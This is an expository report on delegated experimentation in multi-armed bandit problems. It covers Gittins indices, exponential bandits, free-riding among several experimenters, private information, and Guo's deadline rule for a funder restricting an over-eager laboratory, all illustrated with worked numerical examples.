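# Delegating experimentation to self-interested agents in multi-armed bandit problems

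## The bandit problem and what changes when others pull the arms

Delegated experimentation, a topic in economic theory and theoretical computer science, concerns a party who wants uncertain options tried out but has to rely on people with their own interests to do it. A typical case involves a research funder and a laboratory. The laboratory can work on a new line of research that may never produce anything, or on a routine line that reliably produces modest results. Only work on the new line will show whether it is any good, but that work takes time away from routine output. The funder wants the laboratory to try the new line for a while and return to the routine one if nothing comes of it. The scientists also want to try for a while, but they gain more from a discovery than the funder does, and they know more about the chances. Left alone, they will probably continue longer than the funder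 would like.

Economists call the funder the principal and the laboratory the agent. The principal sets the rules and wants the experimentation to serve her own objective, but the agent does the work and maximises his own payoff. We need to know what the principal would do if she ran the laboratory herself to see what she loses by delegating.

### One decision-maker, several arms

The funder's question is a multi-armed bandit problem when a single person is in charge. An arm is an option that the decision-maker can try repeatedly without fully knowing its payoffs. A pull is one trial of an arm, or one unit of time or money spent on it. The terms come from slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, traces the problem to a 1933 article by William Thompson on medical trials. It traces the name to a two-lever machine that Frederick Mosteller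 and Robert Bush commissioned in the 1950s to study how people learn.

In one illustration, a player has pulled each of two levers, or arms, five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid $4 on average and the right lever $2, so staying with the left looks better on the evidence so far. But five pulls are not many, and if the right lever is actually better, a player who never returns to it will never find out. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, describe this as a tension between exploration (trying each arm to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm the player believes is best).

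How much exploring is worthwhile depends on the player's belief and her discount rate. Her belief is the set of probabilities she assigns to what each arm might be, which she revises by Bayes' rule after every pull. A payoff that arrives at time t counts for only e^(−rt) of its face value, where r is the discount rate. Pulling an arm that looks inferior lowers her expected payoff now but may help her choose better later, and the expected gain from those better choices is the value of information. If no result of the pull could change what she does next, the information has no value. A player who discounts heavily will explore little, because the gains from exploring come later.

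Computer scientists usually judge a player by her regret, which is how far her total reward falls short of what she would get by always pulling the best arm. If the best arm yields μ* per pull on average, her regret over n pulls is nμ* minus her expected total reward. For arms that yield either 1 or 0 with fixed unknown probabilities, Lattimore and Szepesvári report that the worst-case regret of any policy grows at least as fast as the square root of n, and that some policies achieve this rate. Under those policies, a hundredfold increase in pulls raises worst-case regret only about tenfold, so the regret per pull shrinks towards zero.

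Economists more often assume a prior belief and a discount rate, and then ask for the exactly optimal policy. John Gittins found a simple one for independent arms in the 1970s. It gives each arm a number, now called its Gittins index, which is the sure payoff per period that would leave the player indifferent between taking that payoff and pulling the arm, if those were her only options. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, state the theorem that, with independent arms, a policy is optimal if and only if it always pulls an arm with the highest index. The player can compute each index without looking at the other arms, which turns one very large problem into many small ones.

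Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the same number a second reading, as a fair charge. It is the most a gambler would pay per period for the right to pull this arm at least once more and to quit whenever he likes afterwards. In symbols, the index is the largest value, over all rules for when to stop, of

expected discounted reward until stopping ÷ expected discounted time until stopping.

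An uncertain arm's index is higher than its average payoff because the experimenter is free to stop pulling it. Weber gives the example of a choice between two drugs, with a discount factor of 0.9 per patient. One has cured 2 patients and failed 3, and the other has cured 6 and failed 7. Starting from a uniform prior, the estimated cure rates are 0.43 and 0.47, yet the first drug has the slightly higher index and should go to the next patient. Less is known about it, so its true cure rate has more room to exceed the estimate, and if it does badly, later patients can be given the other drug. Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile. It can fail when the arms' payoffs are correlated, for example, although policies built on the index often still perform well.

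### The exponential bandit

Much of the economics of delegated experimentation uses an especially tractable two-armed bandit, which *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) sets out in detail. The safe arm pays a known flow s. The risky arm is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. A bad arm never pays anything, while a good arm produces successes at random moments, at an average rate of λ per unit of time. Each success is worth h, so a good arm yields an average flow of g = λh. The model assumes g > s, so a good risky arm pays more on average than the safe arm.

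Let p be the probability that the risky arm is good. The first success settles the matter, since a bad arm cannot produce one, and p jumps to 1. Until then every moment of failure is mildly bad news. Over a short interval dt a good arm stays silent with probability 1 − λdt and a bad arm with certainty, so Bayes' rule turns p into p(1 − λdt) / (1 − pλdt). To first order this is a fall of

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

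The odds against the arm, (1 − p)/p, are easier to work with because they grow exponentially at rate λ while no news arrives. The time the belief takes to fall from one level to another is the logarithm of the ratio of the final odds to the initial odds, divided by λ.

The risky arm gives gp on average and the safe arm gives s, so a lone decision-maker who is myopic, looking only at the current flow, gives up on the risky arm when p falls to s/g. This cutoff equals 1/(1 + η), where the benefit-cost ratio η = (g − s)/s is her net flow gain from a good risky arm divided by the safe payoff she forgoes.

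A decision-maker who looks ahead goes further. At belief p, one more instant on the risky arm costs her s − gp in forgone flow. In return, with probability λp per unit of time, a success arrives and her flow rises from s to g for good, a gain with present value (g − s)/r. At the point where she is just willing to stop, cost and benefit are equal:

s − gp = λp(g − s)/r.

Solving for p gives the lone cutoff,

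p* = r / (r + (λ + r)η).

This is the single-player case of the solution in Keller and colleagues, rewritten in terms of η. The cutoff p* is below the myopic cutoff, and between the two she experiments only for what she might learn. As she becomes more impatient (r grows), p* approaches the myopic cutoff, 1/(1 + η), and this region disappears. If she is very patient, she hardly ever gives up. A higher λ, with η held fixed, also lowers p*, because good news would come sooner.

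Solving the same equation for s at a fixed p gives the risky arm's Gittins index, (r + λ)gp / (r + λp). The player pulls the risky arm as long as this index exceeds the safe flow s.

### A running example

Suppose r = λ = 1 and the safe arm gives both parties a flow of 1. A good risky arm gives the principal a flow of 2, so her η is 1, and gives the agent a flow of 3, so his η is 2. If the unit of time is ten years, the risky arm could be a research line that, if good, produces a discovery about once a decade, and the parties discount the future at roughly 10% a year. Both initially believe the line is good with probability 1/2.

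| | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio η | 1 | 2 |
| Myopic cutoff | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Lone cutoff | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Stopping time without success, from a prior of 1/2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Chance of abandoning a good arm | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The principal would try the new line for about seven years and the agent for about fourteen. The principal starts at her myopic cutoff, so all seven of her years are an investment in information. Her index for the risky arm is initially 4/3, while its average flow is 1.

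The last row of the table shows that even optimal experimentation leads to mistakes. A good arm produces no success by time T with probability e^(−λT), which is one half at T = ln 2. The principal, acting alone and rationally, therefore abandons half of all good research lines, because avoiding those errors would mean spending too long on the bad ones.

### Where the interests part

In the standard bandit problem, the player who pays for a pull also gets all the information it produces, and the arms are machines. Lattimore and Szepesvári remark that settings where the environment contains strategic agents would need a book of their own. In *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a survey of the economic research, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) add motivation as a third concern alongside exploration and exploitation, because somebody now has to be induced to experiment.

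What one party learns may be useful to others. Keller and colleagues give the examples of health authorities in different jurisdictions trying the same new drug and oil companies exploring the same site. Everyone learns from a success anywhere, but the party running the trial bears its cost, so each is tempted to wait for the others to experiment (free-riding). This conflict can arise even when all parties have the same preferences.

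The parties in the running example, from Guo's (2016) *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, do differ in tastes. The principal and the agent would both want the risky arm if they knew it was good, and neither would want it if they knew it was bad. They disagree only about how much failure to tolerate before giving up. Guo suggests that the agent might have the higher η because the principal's resources are costly to her, because the project is one of her many responsibilities, or because a success advances the agent's career on top of its direct value.

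The funder could easily handle a difference in preferences alone. If she knows that the prior is 1/2 and can see what the laboratory does, she can order it to stop at 0.69 and lose nothing. She has difficulty when the agent has private information, which economists call his type. In Guo's model, the type is the agent's prior belief that the arm is good. In other models, it is his skill or the value of an arm he owns.

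Effort can be hidden too. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study a principal who observes neither the agent's ability nor his work. Their example is Netflix hiring a firm to make its film recommendations 10% more accurate, when nobody knows at first whether the target is attainable in the time available. If no success arrives, the arm may be bad, or the agent may not have pulled it. Suppose the laboratory in the running example secretly idles until time 0.69. The funder thinks it has been working and has lowered her belief that the arm is good to 1/3. The laboratory has learned nothing, so its belief is still 1/2. Only the laboratory knows that the two beliefs now differ.

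### The principal's benchmark and her tools

The benchmark for all of these problems is the first best, which is the outcome the principal would choose if she had the agents' information and controlled their actions. In this report, giving up value means falling short of the first best.

The running example shows how to measure the shortfall. Suppose someone works the risky arm until time T and leaves unless a success has come. If the arm is bad, it takes up a share 1 − e^(−rT) of all discounted time. If it is good, the share is 1 − e^(−(r+λ)T), which is larger because a success keeps the work going for ever. With a safe flow of 1, the principal's gain over never experimenting, expressed as a constant flow, is

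pη(1 − e^(−(r+λ)T)) − (1 − p)(1 − e^(−rT)).

At her own stopping time, ln 2, this comes to 3/8 − 1/4 = 1/8. At the agent's, ln 4, it comes to 15/32 − 12/32 = 3/32. Letting him choose when to stop therefore lowers her payoff by 1/32, a quarter of what experimentation could have brought her. Regret is a much harsher standard, because it compares her with someone who knew from the start which arm was better. That person would average a flow of 1.5, and the first best reaches only 1.125. Most of that gap comes from not knowing which arm is better, and it would remain even if the principal did all the work herself.

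Suppose now that the agent's prior is private and is either 1/2 or 2/3. The funder asks him which it is and plans to give him the time she would choose for the prior he reports. For 2/3 that time is ln 4, since the odds against the arm have to grow from 1/2 to 2. But an agent with a prior of 1/2 wants ln 4 for himself, so he will say 2/3. The funder's plan fails because it is not incentive compatible. Rules are incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully or by following the recommendation he receives.

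By the revelation principle, the principal can achieve with a direct question anything she could achieve with a more elaborate scheme, such as a menu of budgets or a series of reviews. Whatever the scheme, an agent of each type will play it in some way and end up with some outcome. She could instead ask the agent for his type and give him that type's outcome, and he would have no reason to lie. She therefore needs to search only over incentive-compatible direct questions. In Guo's setting, the principal chooses one policy π(θ) for each type θ, such that type θ never prefers the policy meant for another type.

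The principle is just as useful for proving impossibility. In *Popular information*, its lay account of that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) gives the example of a piano sale between two people who each know only their own valuation. No incentive-compatible direct mechanism with voluntary participation guarantees a sale whenever the buyer values the piano more, so no bargaining procedure does either. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best achievable outcome is that they trade only when the buyer's valuation is higher by at least a quarter. Private information can therefore prevent the first best even without laziness or hidden action.

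All this assumes commitment, meaning that the principal can bind herself to a rule in advance and keep to it even after she learns things that make her want to change it. If a funder asks for honest odds and then uses the answer to cut the grant, she will not get honest odds again. Doval and Skreta note that theorists often assume commitment for technical convenience, because the revelation principle then turns the choice of a mechanism into a constrained optimisation problem. A real funder may not be able to bind herself for fourteen years.

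The models also differ in whether they allow transfers, meaning payments between the principal and the agent. Guo rules them out, so the funder can only restrict what the laboratory does. With transfers, the principal can pay the agent to report his prior honestly. In the two-prior example, an agent with a prior of 1/2 values the longer time at 9/16 above the safe flow and the shorter time at 1/2 above it. To stop him from claiming 2/3, she must pay him at least 1/16 for reporting his true prior, assuming money is worth the same to both. This payment is an information rent, a payoff she has to leave him because of what he privately knows. It is twice the 1/32 she would lose by giving him the longer time and paying nothing, so here she would do better to accept some excess experimentation than to pay to eliminate all of it.

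Agents can also be tempted to delay work or rely on others to do it. In *Experimentation in organizations* (Moroni, 2022), a principal hires a team for a risky project with two milestones. As the members work without success, their private beliefs about the project's feasibility decline. The principal has to leave them rents to keep them from procrastinating or free-riding on each other's discoveries. To reduce those rents, she ends the project inefficiently early, so she loses value both through the rents she still pays and through the discoveries she forgoes.

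## Agents who experiment with no one in charge

A funder who supports several laboratories working on the same question loses nothing by delegating without rules if they would try the new line for as long as she wants. In most models, though, they stop too early, even when their tastes match hers exactly, because each laboratory pays for its own trials while all of them learn from the results. She then gets too little experimentation, unlike in the running example, where the over-eager laboratory experiments too much.

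### What each player gains from a trial

*Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the two-armed bandit to many players. Each of N players has a copy of the same risky arm and a safe arm that yields a known flow payoff s. The risky arms are either all good or all bad. Players see each other's choices and payoffs. One player's choices never directly change another's payoffs, so information is the only link between them. This information is a public good, since every player can use it no matter who produced it.

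In this version, the risky arm yields a noisy payoff of α dt + σ dZ over a short interval dt. The average α is higher for a good arm than for a bad one, and dZ is random noise with mean zero (Brownian motion). No single observation reveals whether the arms are good, so the shared belief p that they are good moves up and down in tiny steps. It moves faster when the gap between the two averages is large relative to the noise.

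Let c be the flow payoff a player gives up by pulling the risky arm at the current belief, and let b be the value to one player of the information from one pull. If K of the other players are pulling, his own payoff, expressed as a constant flow, satisfies

v = s + Kb + max(b − c, 0).

Each player gets the safe flow, the free information from the others' pulls, and any net gain from pulling himself. He pulls when b, the value to him of the information from his own pull, exceeds c, the payoff he gives up to get it. A planner who cares about the whole group would count that information once for each of the N players and have him pull when Nb exceeds c. When c lies between b and Nb, a pull would benefit the group, but no player wants to make it.

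The formula assumes that players look only at the current belief when they choose an arm, and ignore who did what in the past. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing his own strategy alone.)

Hörner and Skrzypacz explain the incentives by supposing that all the other players behave as if they were alone, pulling the risky arm above the lone cutoff and the safe arm below it. Just above that cutoff, a player on his own would barely be willing to pull the risky arm. When others are already producing information, he has less reason to pull it but gives up just as much by doing so. He therefore switches to the safe arm, which is called the free-rider effect.

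Just below the cutoff, no one else pulls the risky arm, and a lone player would be barely unwilling to pull it. But if a trial can raise the shared belief above the cutoff without settling whether the risky arm is better, the others will start experimenting, and he can learn from their results without pulling himself. So he pulls at beliefs where he would have given up on his own. Bolton and Harris called this the encouragement effect. The best reply to players who each act as if alone is therefore to play safe at low beliefs, risky just below the cutoff, safe just above it, and risky again at high beliefs.

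The two effects partly offset each other. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium of the Brownian model, players stop using the risky arm at a belief below the cutoff for a player acting alone but above the one a planner would choose. They also split their time between the arms over a range of beliefs where the planner would have them all use only the risky arm.

### Two laboratories and a conclusive success

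Keller and colleagues replaced the Brownian arm with the exponential one, on which a bad arm never succeeds and one success proves the arm good. The group's optimal cutoff balances the same cost and benefit as the lone cutoff, except that a success now raises the flow of all N players. At the stopping point,

s − gp = Nλp(g − s)/r,

which gives the joint cutoff

p*(N) = r / (r + (Nλ + r)η).

At N = 1 this is the lone cutoff. It falls as N grows, because more players benefit from each discovery.

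Suppose the funder in the running example now supports two laboratories that share her tastes (η = 1), with r = λ = 1 and a prior of 1/2. The joint cutoff is 1/4 and the lone cutoff is 1/3. Without a success, the belief falls to 1/4 after ln 3 ≈ 1.10 units of combined work, or eleven laboratory-years. Two laboratories working at the same time therefore stop after five and a half years, and they abandon a good line with probability 1/3. A single laboratory stops after about seven years and abandons a good line with probability 1/2.

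Left to themselves, the two laboratories experiment no more in total than one would alone. In the unique symmetric Markov equilibrium that Keller and colleagues found, all experimentation ends at the cutoff where a lone player would stop, however many players there are. There is no encouragement effect, because a player gains from encouraging others only if his trial makes them more likely to experiment later and their later experiments are worth something to him. Here only a success can encourage them, and after a success he already knows that the arm is good, so their experiments teach him nothing new. Below the cutoff he therefore faces the same trade-off as a lone player, and he stops.

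The laboratories also cut back their work on the risky arm early. A player is willing to split his time only if b equals c, and the payoff formula then becomes v = s + Kc. With two laboratories, each must spend a share (v − s)/c of its time on the risky arm. In the example, both work on it full time only until the belief falls to about 0.456, which takes less than a year. By the time the belief reaches 0.4, each laboratory spends only 14% of its time on the risky arm. The belief approaches 1/3 but never reaches it.

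Taking turns helps, and Keller and colleagues constructed equilibria in which one player works on the risky arm while the other free-rides, and then they swap. At least one swap is unavoidable. Suppose one player did all the late work. The free-rider would have the higher payoff, and since a player wants to join in once its payoff v exceeds s + Kc, the free-rider would reach that point at a lower belief than the player doing the work. Over some range of beliefs, the free-rider would then want to pull the risky arm while the other player would want to stop. For the same reason, no Markov equilibrium has every player following a simple cutoff.

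Turn-taking speeds up learning, most of all when the players share the costly phase evenly. But if they swap only finitely often, someone has to be last, and he stops at the cutoff he would use alone. Keller and colleagues avoided this by letting the players swap infinitely often within a finite time, in shorter and shorter turns, so that nobody is last. The total amount of experimentation can then come close to the joint optimum, although the players still do it too slowly. This depends on continuous time and has no counterpart when players can change arms only at fixed intervals, however short.

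### When a success proves less, or silence is good news

The encouragement effect returns if a success is good news without being proof. In the model of Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, a bad arm also succeeds now and then, at a rate λ₀ lower than the good arm's rate λ₁. A success raises the belief from p to

j(p) = λ₁p / (pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₀),

which is always below 1. After a success by the pioneer, the others may come back to the risky arm, and he still has something to learn from them. Keller and Rady proved that in every Markov perfect equilibrium of this game at least one player keeps going below the lone cutoff. All of these equilibria remain inefficient, though. Some equilibria with turn-taking leave every player better off than the symmetric one, including the player who experiments last.

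News can also be bad, as when a new drug works well but may have a rare and serious side effect. In this kind of model, a breakdown proves the arm bad, and each period without one makes everyone more optimistic. An agent whose belief is just below the cutoff for experimenting alone can therefore get the others to join by trying the arm for a while without a breakdown. The encouragement effect persists even though the news is conclusive.

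The timing of the damage also differs. With conclusive successes, free-riding is worst towards the end, as beliefs fall to the cutoff. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that with breakdowns, the symmetric equilibrium starts slowly and speeds up. Once the belief passes a certain threshold, all the players use the risky arm full time, as a planner would want, until a breakdown occurs. A funder in that setting mainly has to help agents start, whereas with conclusive successes she has to keep them working as they grow pessimistic.

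### Strategies that punish idleness

The models so far restrict players to Markov strategies, so if one laboratory idles for a year, the others see it but cannot retaliate. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) dropped this restriction and let strategies depend on the whole history. They allowed players to change arms only at intervals of length Δ and studied what happens as Δ shrinks to zero.

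In their best equilibria, roughly, everyone pulls the risky arm until beliefs about it fall to some low level. If anyone switches to the safe arm too soon, the group enters a punishment phase in which everyone plays safe unless beliefs are very optimistic. A random draw can return the group from this phase to normal play.

When the belief is just above the joint cutoff, a player may be tempted to stop. If he does, the others stop too. If the belief is also below his lone cutoff, he would then prefer the safe arm for good, so his choice in effect decides whether the whole group continues. He weighs the expected payoff he gives up by pulling once against the information from N pulls, which is the planner's calculation.

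The weak point is a success by the others in the very interval in which he idles. If the belief jumps above the lone cutoff, he will happily experiment on his own and the threat loses some of its force. For players who learn only from successes, Hörner and colleagues found that the first best is attainable in the limit exactly when

j(p*(N)) ≤ p*(1),

so that even after a success at the joint cutoff, a player on his own would stay with the safe arm. This cannot hold if λ₀ is no more than λ₁/N. With five players, a bad arm would have to succeed more than a fifth as often as a good one. Above that ratio, successes must also come often enough relative to the discount rate.

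One of their examples has five players, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.2. The joint cutoff is 0.270 and the lone cutoff is 0.455. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, experimentation stops at 0.450, barely below the lone cutoff. In the best equilibrium with punishments, it stops at 0.399.

If a success is conclusive, it raises the belief to 1, and no punishment is possible afterwards. As a result, no equilibrium sustains experimentation below the cutoff belief at which a lone agent would stop. Punishments can still keep everyone working at full speed until the belief falls to that cutoff. The figures for the two laboratories follow.

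| | One laboratory alone | Two, symmetric Markov equilibrium | Two, best equilibrium | Two, joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at which work stops | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Total work without a success | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Payoff per laboratory (safe flow = 1) | 1.125 | 1.147 | 1.177 | 1.192 |

Sharing results could raise each laboratory's payoff by 0.067. The laboratories get about a third of that gain in the symmetric Markov equilibrium and about three quarters in the best equilibrium. So in the symmetric equilibrium, the funder loses more from delay than from experimentation ending early.

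The result is most favourable with Brownian payoffs. If these carry any information about the arm, players can attain the first best for all parameter values in the limit as the interval length Δ goes to zero. The belief moves in tiny steps, so in one short interval good news is very unlikely to push it above the cutoff for a player acting alone, and the threat of punishment stays credible. As Δ shrinks, a player's saving from idling for one interval falls in proportion to Δ, but his loss from the punishment falls only like Δ^(3/4), so the loss exceeds the saving when intervals are short enough.

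Hörner and colleagues conclude that the familiar inefficiency comes from the Markov assumption, not from bandit problems themselves. A funder should probably still not count on the inefficiency disappearing, because the same games also have equilibria in which the players do no better on average than they would alone, and nothing guarantees that the laboratories will settle on a good one. The laboratories also have to see each other's effort, which members of a team often cannot do. The theorem does not cover breakdowns (bad-news games), although Hörner and Skrzypacz, relying on an earlier draft, listed them among the efficient cases.

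### When players know different things

The players in all these models share one belief. In *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016), one of two players privately receives a noisy signal about the arm before play begins, which leaves him either optimistic or pessimistic. He is like a trained farmer trying a new crop next to a novice. Both players then see all actions and outcomes, and one success proves that the arm is good.

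The expert's effort now reveals something about his signal. An optimist keeps working through early failures, so a pessimist can pass for one by working too. In one phase of the equilibrium that Dong constructs, the pessimist is indifferent between pretending and giving up, and does each with some probability. The longer the expert keeps working, the more likely the novice thinks he is an optimist. Her effort rises over time although nothing has succeeded, while his stays high. That combination never occurs in a Markov equilibrium between equally informed players. Her effort has to rise because the pessimist loses hope with every failure and will keep pretending only if she experiments more. This phase can last until the pessimist's belief reaches the joint cutoff.

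If the signal is precise enough, total welfare is higher when only one player sees it than when both do. The novice holds back at first, which hurts the optimist, but he is already confident and has little to learn from her. In support, Dong cites field studies in Mozambique and Ghana, where experienced farmers reacted less than novices to their neighbours' choices or to news about a new crop or fertiliser. This support is weak because, as Dong acknowledges, short-sighted farmers who simply knew more would behave the same way.

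Players can also become unequally informed as they play. In *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026) studied two players who take turns choosing an arm and see each other's choices but not each other's results. A player who succeeds stays with the risky arm for ever. A player who keeps choosing it may therefore have succeeded, or may be pretending to have succeeded so that the other will experiment too.

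Suppose a pull costs 5, a good arm pays 18 half the time, the discount factor is 0.64 per round of two moves, and the prior probability that the arm is good is 1/2. Their formulas imply that a lone player stops when this probability falls below 0.398, and a planner stops below 0.294. If results are public and the first pull fails, both players' beliefs drop to 1/3, so they stop after one experiment, although a planner would run a second.

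If results are private, the second player sees only that the first one pulled, which he would have done in any case. The second player's belief is still 1/2, so he pulls as well. Suppose both have failed and it is the first player's turn again. If he pulls a second time, the other will take it as a sign of success and pull too, so by bluffing he gets the information from two pulls while making only one himself. Renault and colleagues call the belief at which this is just worthwhile the encouragement cutoff, which is 0.365 here. The first player's belief is 1/3, so he stops, and the pair has made the two experiments that the planner wanted.

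More generally, they proved that private results never lead to less experimentation in equilibrium than public ones. They obtained tighter bounds for equilibria without randomisation in which players draw sensible inferences, for example that someone who returns to the safe arm has not succeeded. If the prior is above the lone cutoff and the arm is bad, the number of experiments in such an equilibrium is between the planner's number minus two and twice the planner's number. It can come close to double because each player may be counting only his own failures. (*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025), an earlier version, gave the planner's number itself as the lower bound.) The bounds do not cover equilibria with randomisation, and for some priors every equilibrium involves randomisation, particularly when the players are very patient.

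A funder who makes every laboratory publish its failures immediately may therefore get less experimentation. But communication isn't always harmful. Dong describes a model by Heidhues, Rady and Strack in which results are private but players can send messages. If the prior is optimistic enough, some equilibrium reaches the joint optimum, because players who agree to keep quiet about successes grow pessimistic more slowly when they hear nothing.

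### A laboratory test

In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had 100 people play the exponential game at a university in Sydney in 2017. Each group of two or three played six games, which lasted two minutes on average. The safe arm paid 10 per second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 about once every 100 seconds, and the prior was 1/2. With these numbers the lone cutoff is 0.233, and the formula for the joint cutoff gives 0.164 for pairs and 0.127 for groups of three.

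In half of the groups, the members' risky arms were either all good or all bad. In the other half, each arm was good or bad independently, so members could watch each other but had nothing to learn from it. Both halves faced the same random draws.

| | Pairs, shared quality | Pairs, independent | Threes, shared quality | Threes, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky arm before a success | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
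| The same, at beliefs just above the lone cutoff | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Individual games played with a simple cutoff | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time with exactly one player on the risky arm | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Average payoff | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

Some of the gap in the first row can be explained without free-riding, because people who learn from each other's failures become pessimistic sooner. The second row is better evidence of free-riding because it compares players with the same beliefs, in a range where someone free-rides in every Markov equilibrium. In the best equilibrium found by Hörner and colleagues, everyone would play the risky arm in that range, and all would switch to the safe arm once, at the same time. The players instead switched back and forth and left one another to experiment alone, which looks more like the turn-taking of Markov equilibria.

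Some of the restraint was not strategic. Players whose risky arms shared the same quality also held back at more optimistic beliefs, where the risky arm is best whatever the others do. In pairs, they spent 68% of their time on the risky arm at those beliefs, compared with 90% for players with independent arms. The additional drop just above the lone cutoff was statistically significant in pairs but not in groups of three.

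Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, as the theory predicts for conclusive successes. But players with an independent arm still spent between 66% and 76% of their time on the risky arm below the lone cutoff, where they should have stopped altogether. Only two of the six games lasted long enough to show this.

The players also had little to gain from looking for the best equilibrium. For pairs, the expected payoff before any random draws was 1,621 for someone playing optimally alone, about 1,690 in a Markov equilibrium, 1,699 in the best equilibrium and 1,715 at the joint optimum.

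## Limiting an informed agent's discretion without payments

A single laboratory has no others to free-ride on, and the laboratory in the running example works on the risky line for too long. If the funder cannot pay it to report its prior honestly, she can only restrict what it may do, and she has to decide how.

Guo solved this problem for the exponential bandit. The agent's type is his prior, θ, and his benefit-cost ratio, ηₐ, is higher than the principal's, ηₚ. He divides one unit of resource per unit of time between the two arms, and both parties observe the division and every success. The principal knows only the distribution of types. She assigns each type a policy that specifies how to divide the resource at every moment, given the successes so far.

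### Two numbers for every policy

There are a great many such plans. One is to work on the risky arm until the second success and then stop, and another is to work on it full time until the first success and half time afterwards. Guo's first step was to show that only two features of a plan matter to either party. Let w₁ be the share of all discounted time that the risky arm receives if it is good, and w₀ the share it receives if it is bad. A party's gain over never experimenting, in units of the safe flow, is then

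θηw₁ − (1 − θ)w₀.

The arm is good with probability θ and bad with probability 1 − θ. Time on it brings a net gain of η if it is good and a net loss of 1 if it is bad. Both parties are indifferent between two plans with the same w₁ and w₀, whatever the agent believes.

We can therefore draw every plan as a point on a square, with w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₀ on the vertical one. Never using the risky arm is the bottom left corner, and always using it is the top right corner. The plans that stop at some time T if no success has come by then form a curve between these corners. The curve bows below the diagonal because w₁ is larger than w₀. In the running example, stopping at T = ln 2 gives the point (3/4, 1/2).

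The top edge of the figure consists of plans in which the agent works full time until the first success and then works less. A bad arm never succeeds, so w₀ is 1 for all these plans. If the agent abandons the arm as soon as he learns that it is good, w₁ is only 1/2. A straight line from that plan down to the bottom left corner completes the figure, since the principal can randomise between the plans at its two ends. Guo proved that no point outside the figure is feasible.

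Both parties prefer plans further to the right and lower down. Their indifference curves are straight lines with slope θη/(1 − θ), and each party's favourite plan is the point on the stopping curve where the curve has that slope. The agent's lines are steeper, so his favourite plan is further along the curve. In the running example, he wants to stop at time ln(4θ/(1 − θ)) and the principal at ln(2θ/(1 − θ)). If both want to start, he wants to continue for ln 2 longer than she does.

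The wasteful plans inside the figure could still be useful to her, because waste can partly replace payments as an incentive. For instance, she could make a long trial less attractive to the laboratory by requiring it to cut back after a discovery.

### The cutoff rule

Guo proved that, under a condition given below, the principal should not use waste of this kind. The optimal rule lets every type up to some cutoff θ* have his favourite plan, and gives all higher types the plan that θ* would choose. In practice, the principal sets a deadline and lets the agent stop whenever he likes before it.

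Moving the deadline slightly affects only the types for whom it binds. Payoffs are linear in θ, so the principal can treat these types as one agent with their average prior and set the deadline she would want at that prior. The cutoff type is therefore the lowest θ* at which the agent's preferred time equals the time she would choose knowing only that his type is θ* or higher.

Suppose that in the running example the types are uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.8. The average type above θ* is then (θ* + 0.8)/2. The principal's η is half the agent's, so she wants the same stopping time as type θ* if the odds in favour of the arm are twice as high:

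(θ* + 0.8)/(1.2 − θ*) = 2θ*/(1 − θ*).

This simplifies to θ*² − 2.2θ* + 0.8 = 0, and the relevant root is about 0.46. The deadline is ln(4θ*/(1 − θ*)) ≈ 1.22, or about twelve years. The types who reach the deadline have an average prior of about 0.63.

| Agent's prior | Time he wants | Time she wants | Time under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
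| 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| 0.63 | 1.92 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.80 | 2.77 | 2.08 | 1.22 |

Laboratories with a prior between 0.2 and 0.63 experiment for longer than the funder would like. The rule stops those with a higher prior too early, even though their research is the most promising, and the funder accepts this because any laboratory would claim to have a high prior.

The rule brings the funder an expected gain of 0.155 over a safe flow of 1. She would gain 0.125 if she ignored what the laboratory knows and ordered every type to stop at ln 2, which is best for the average prior of 1/2. Giving the laboratory complete freedom would bring her 0.152, and the first best would bring her 0.190. Most of the benefit of delegation here therefore comes from letting the laboratory use its knowledge, and the deadline adds very little. The deadline matters more when the laboratory's preferences are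 further from the funder's. If the agent would never give up on its own, the funder would gain nothing by leaving it free, but she could still gain 0.125 by setting a deadline.

The cutoff rule is optimal if every type θ up to θ* satisfies

ηₐ/(ηₐ − ηₚ) ≥ (3θ − 1) − θ(1 − θ)f′(θ)/f(θ),

where the density f(θ) measures how common types near θ are. Incentive compatibility links the plan of each type to how fast the agent's payoff rises with his type. If we substitute this link into the principal's objective and integrate by parts, her expected payoff becomes a weighted sum of the payoffs of the different agent types. The condition holds when the weights on types up to θ* are not negative. She then wants those types to do as well as possible, which means letting them choose for themselves. The highest type also carries a separate negative weight, which is her reason for a limit at the top.

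The left side is always above 1 and becomes very large when tastes are close. With a uniform distribution, f′ is zero, so the condition holds whenever θ* is at most 2/3, however much tastes differ. In the running example, the left side is 2 and the right side stays below 2. The condition can fail if the density falls steeply somewhere below θ*. In that case, making type θ better off lengthens trials for the many types just below him and shortens them for the few types just above.

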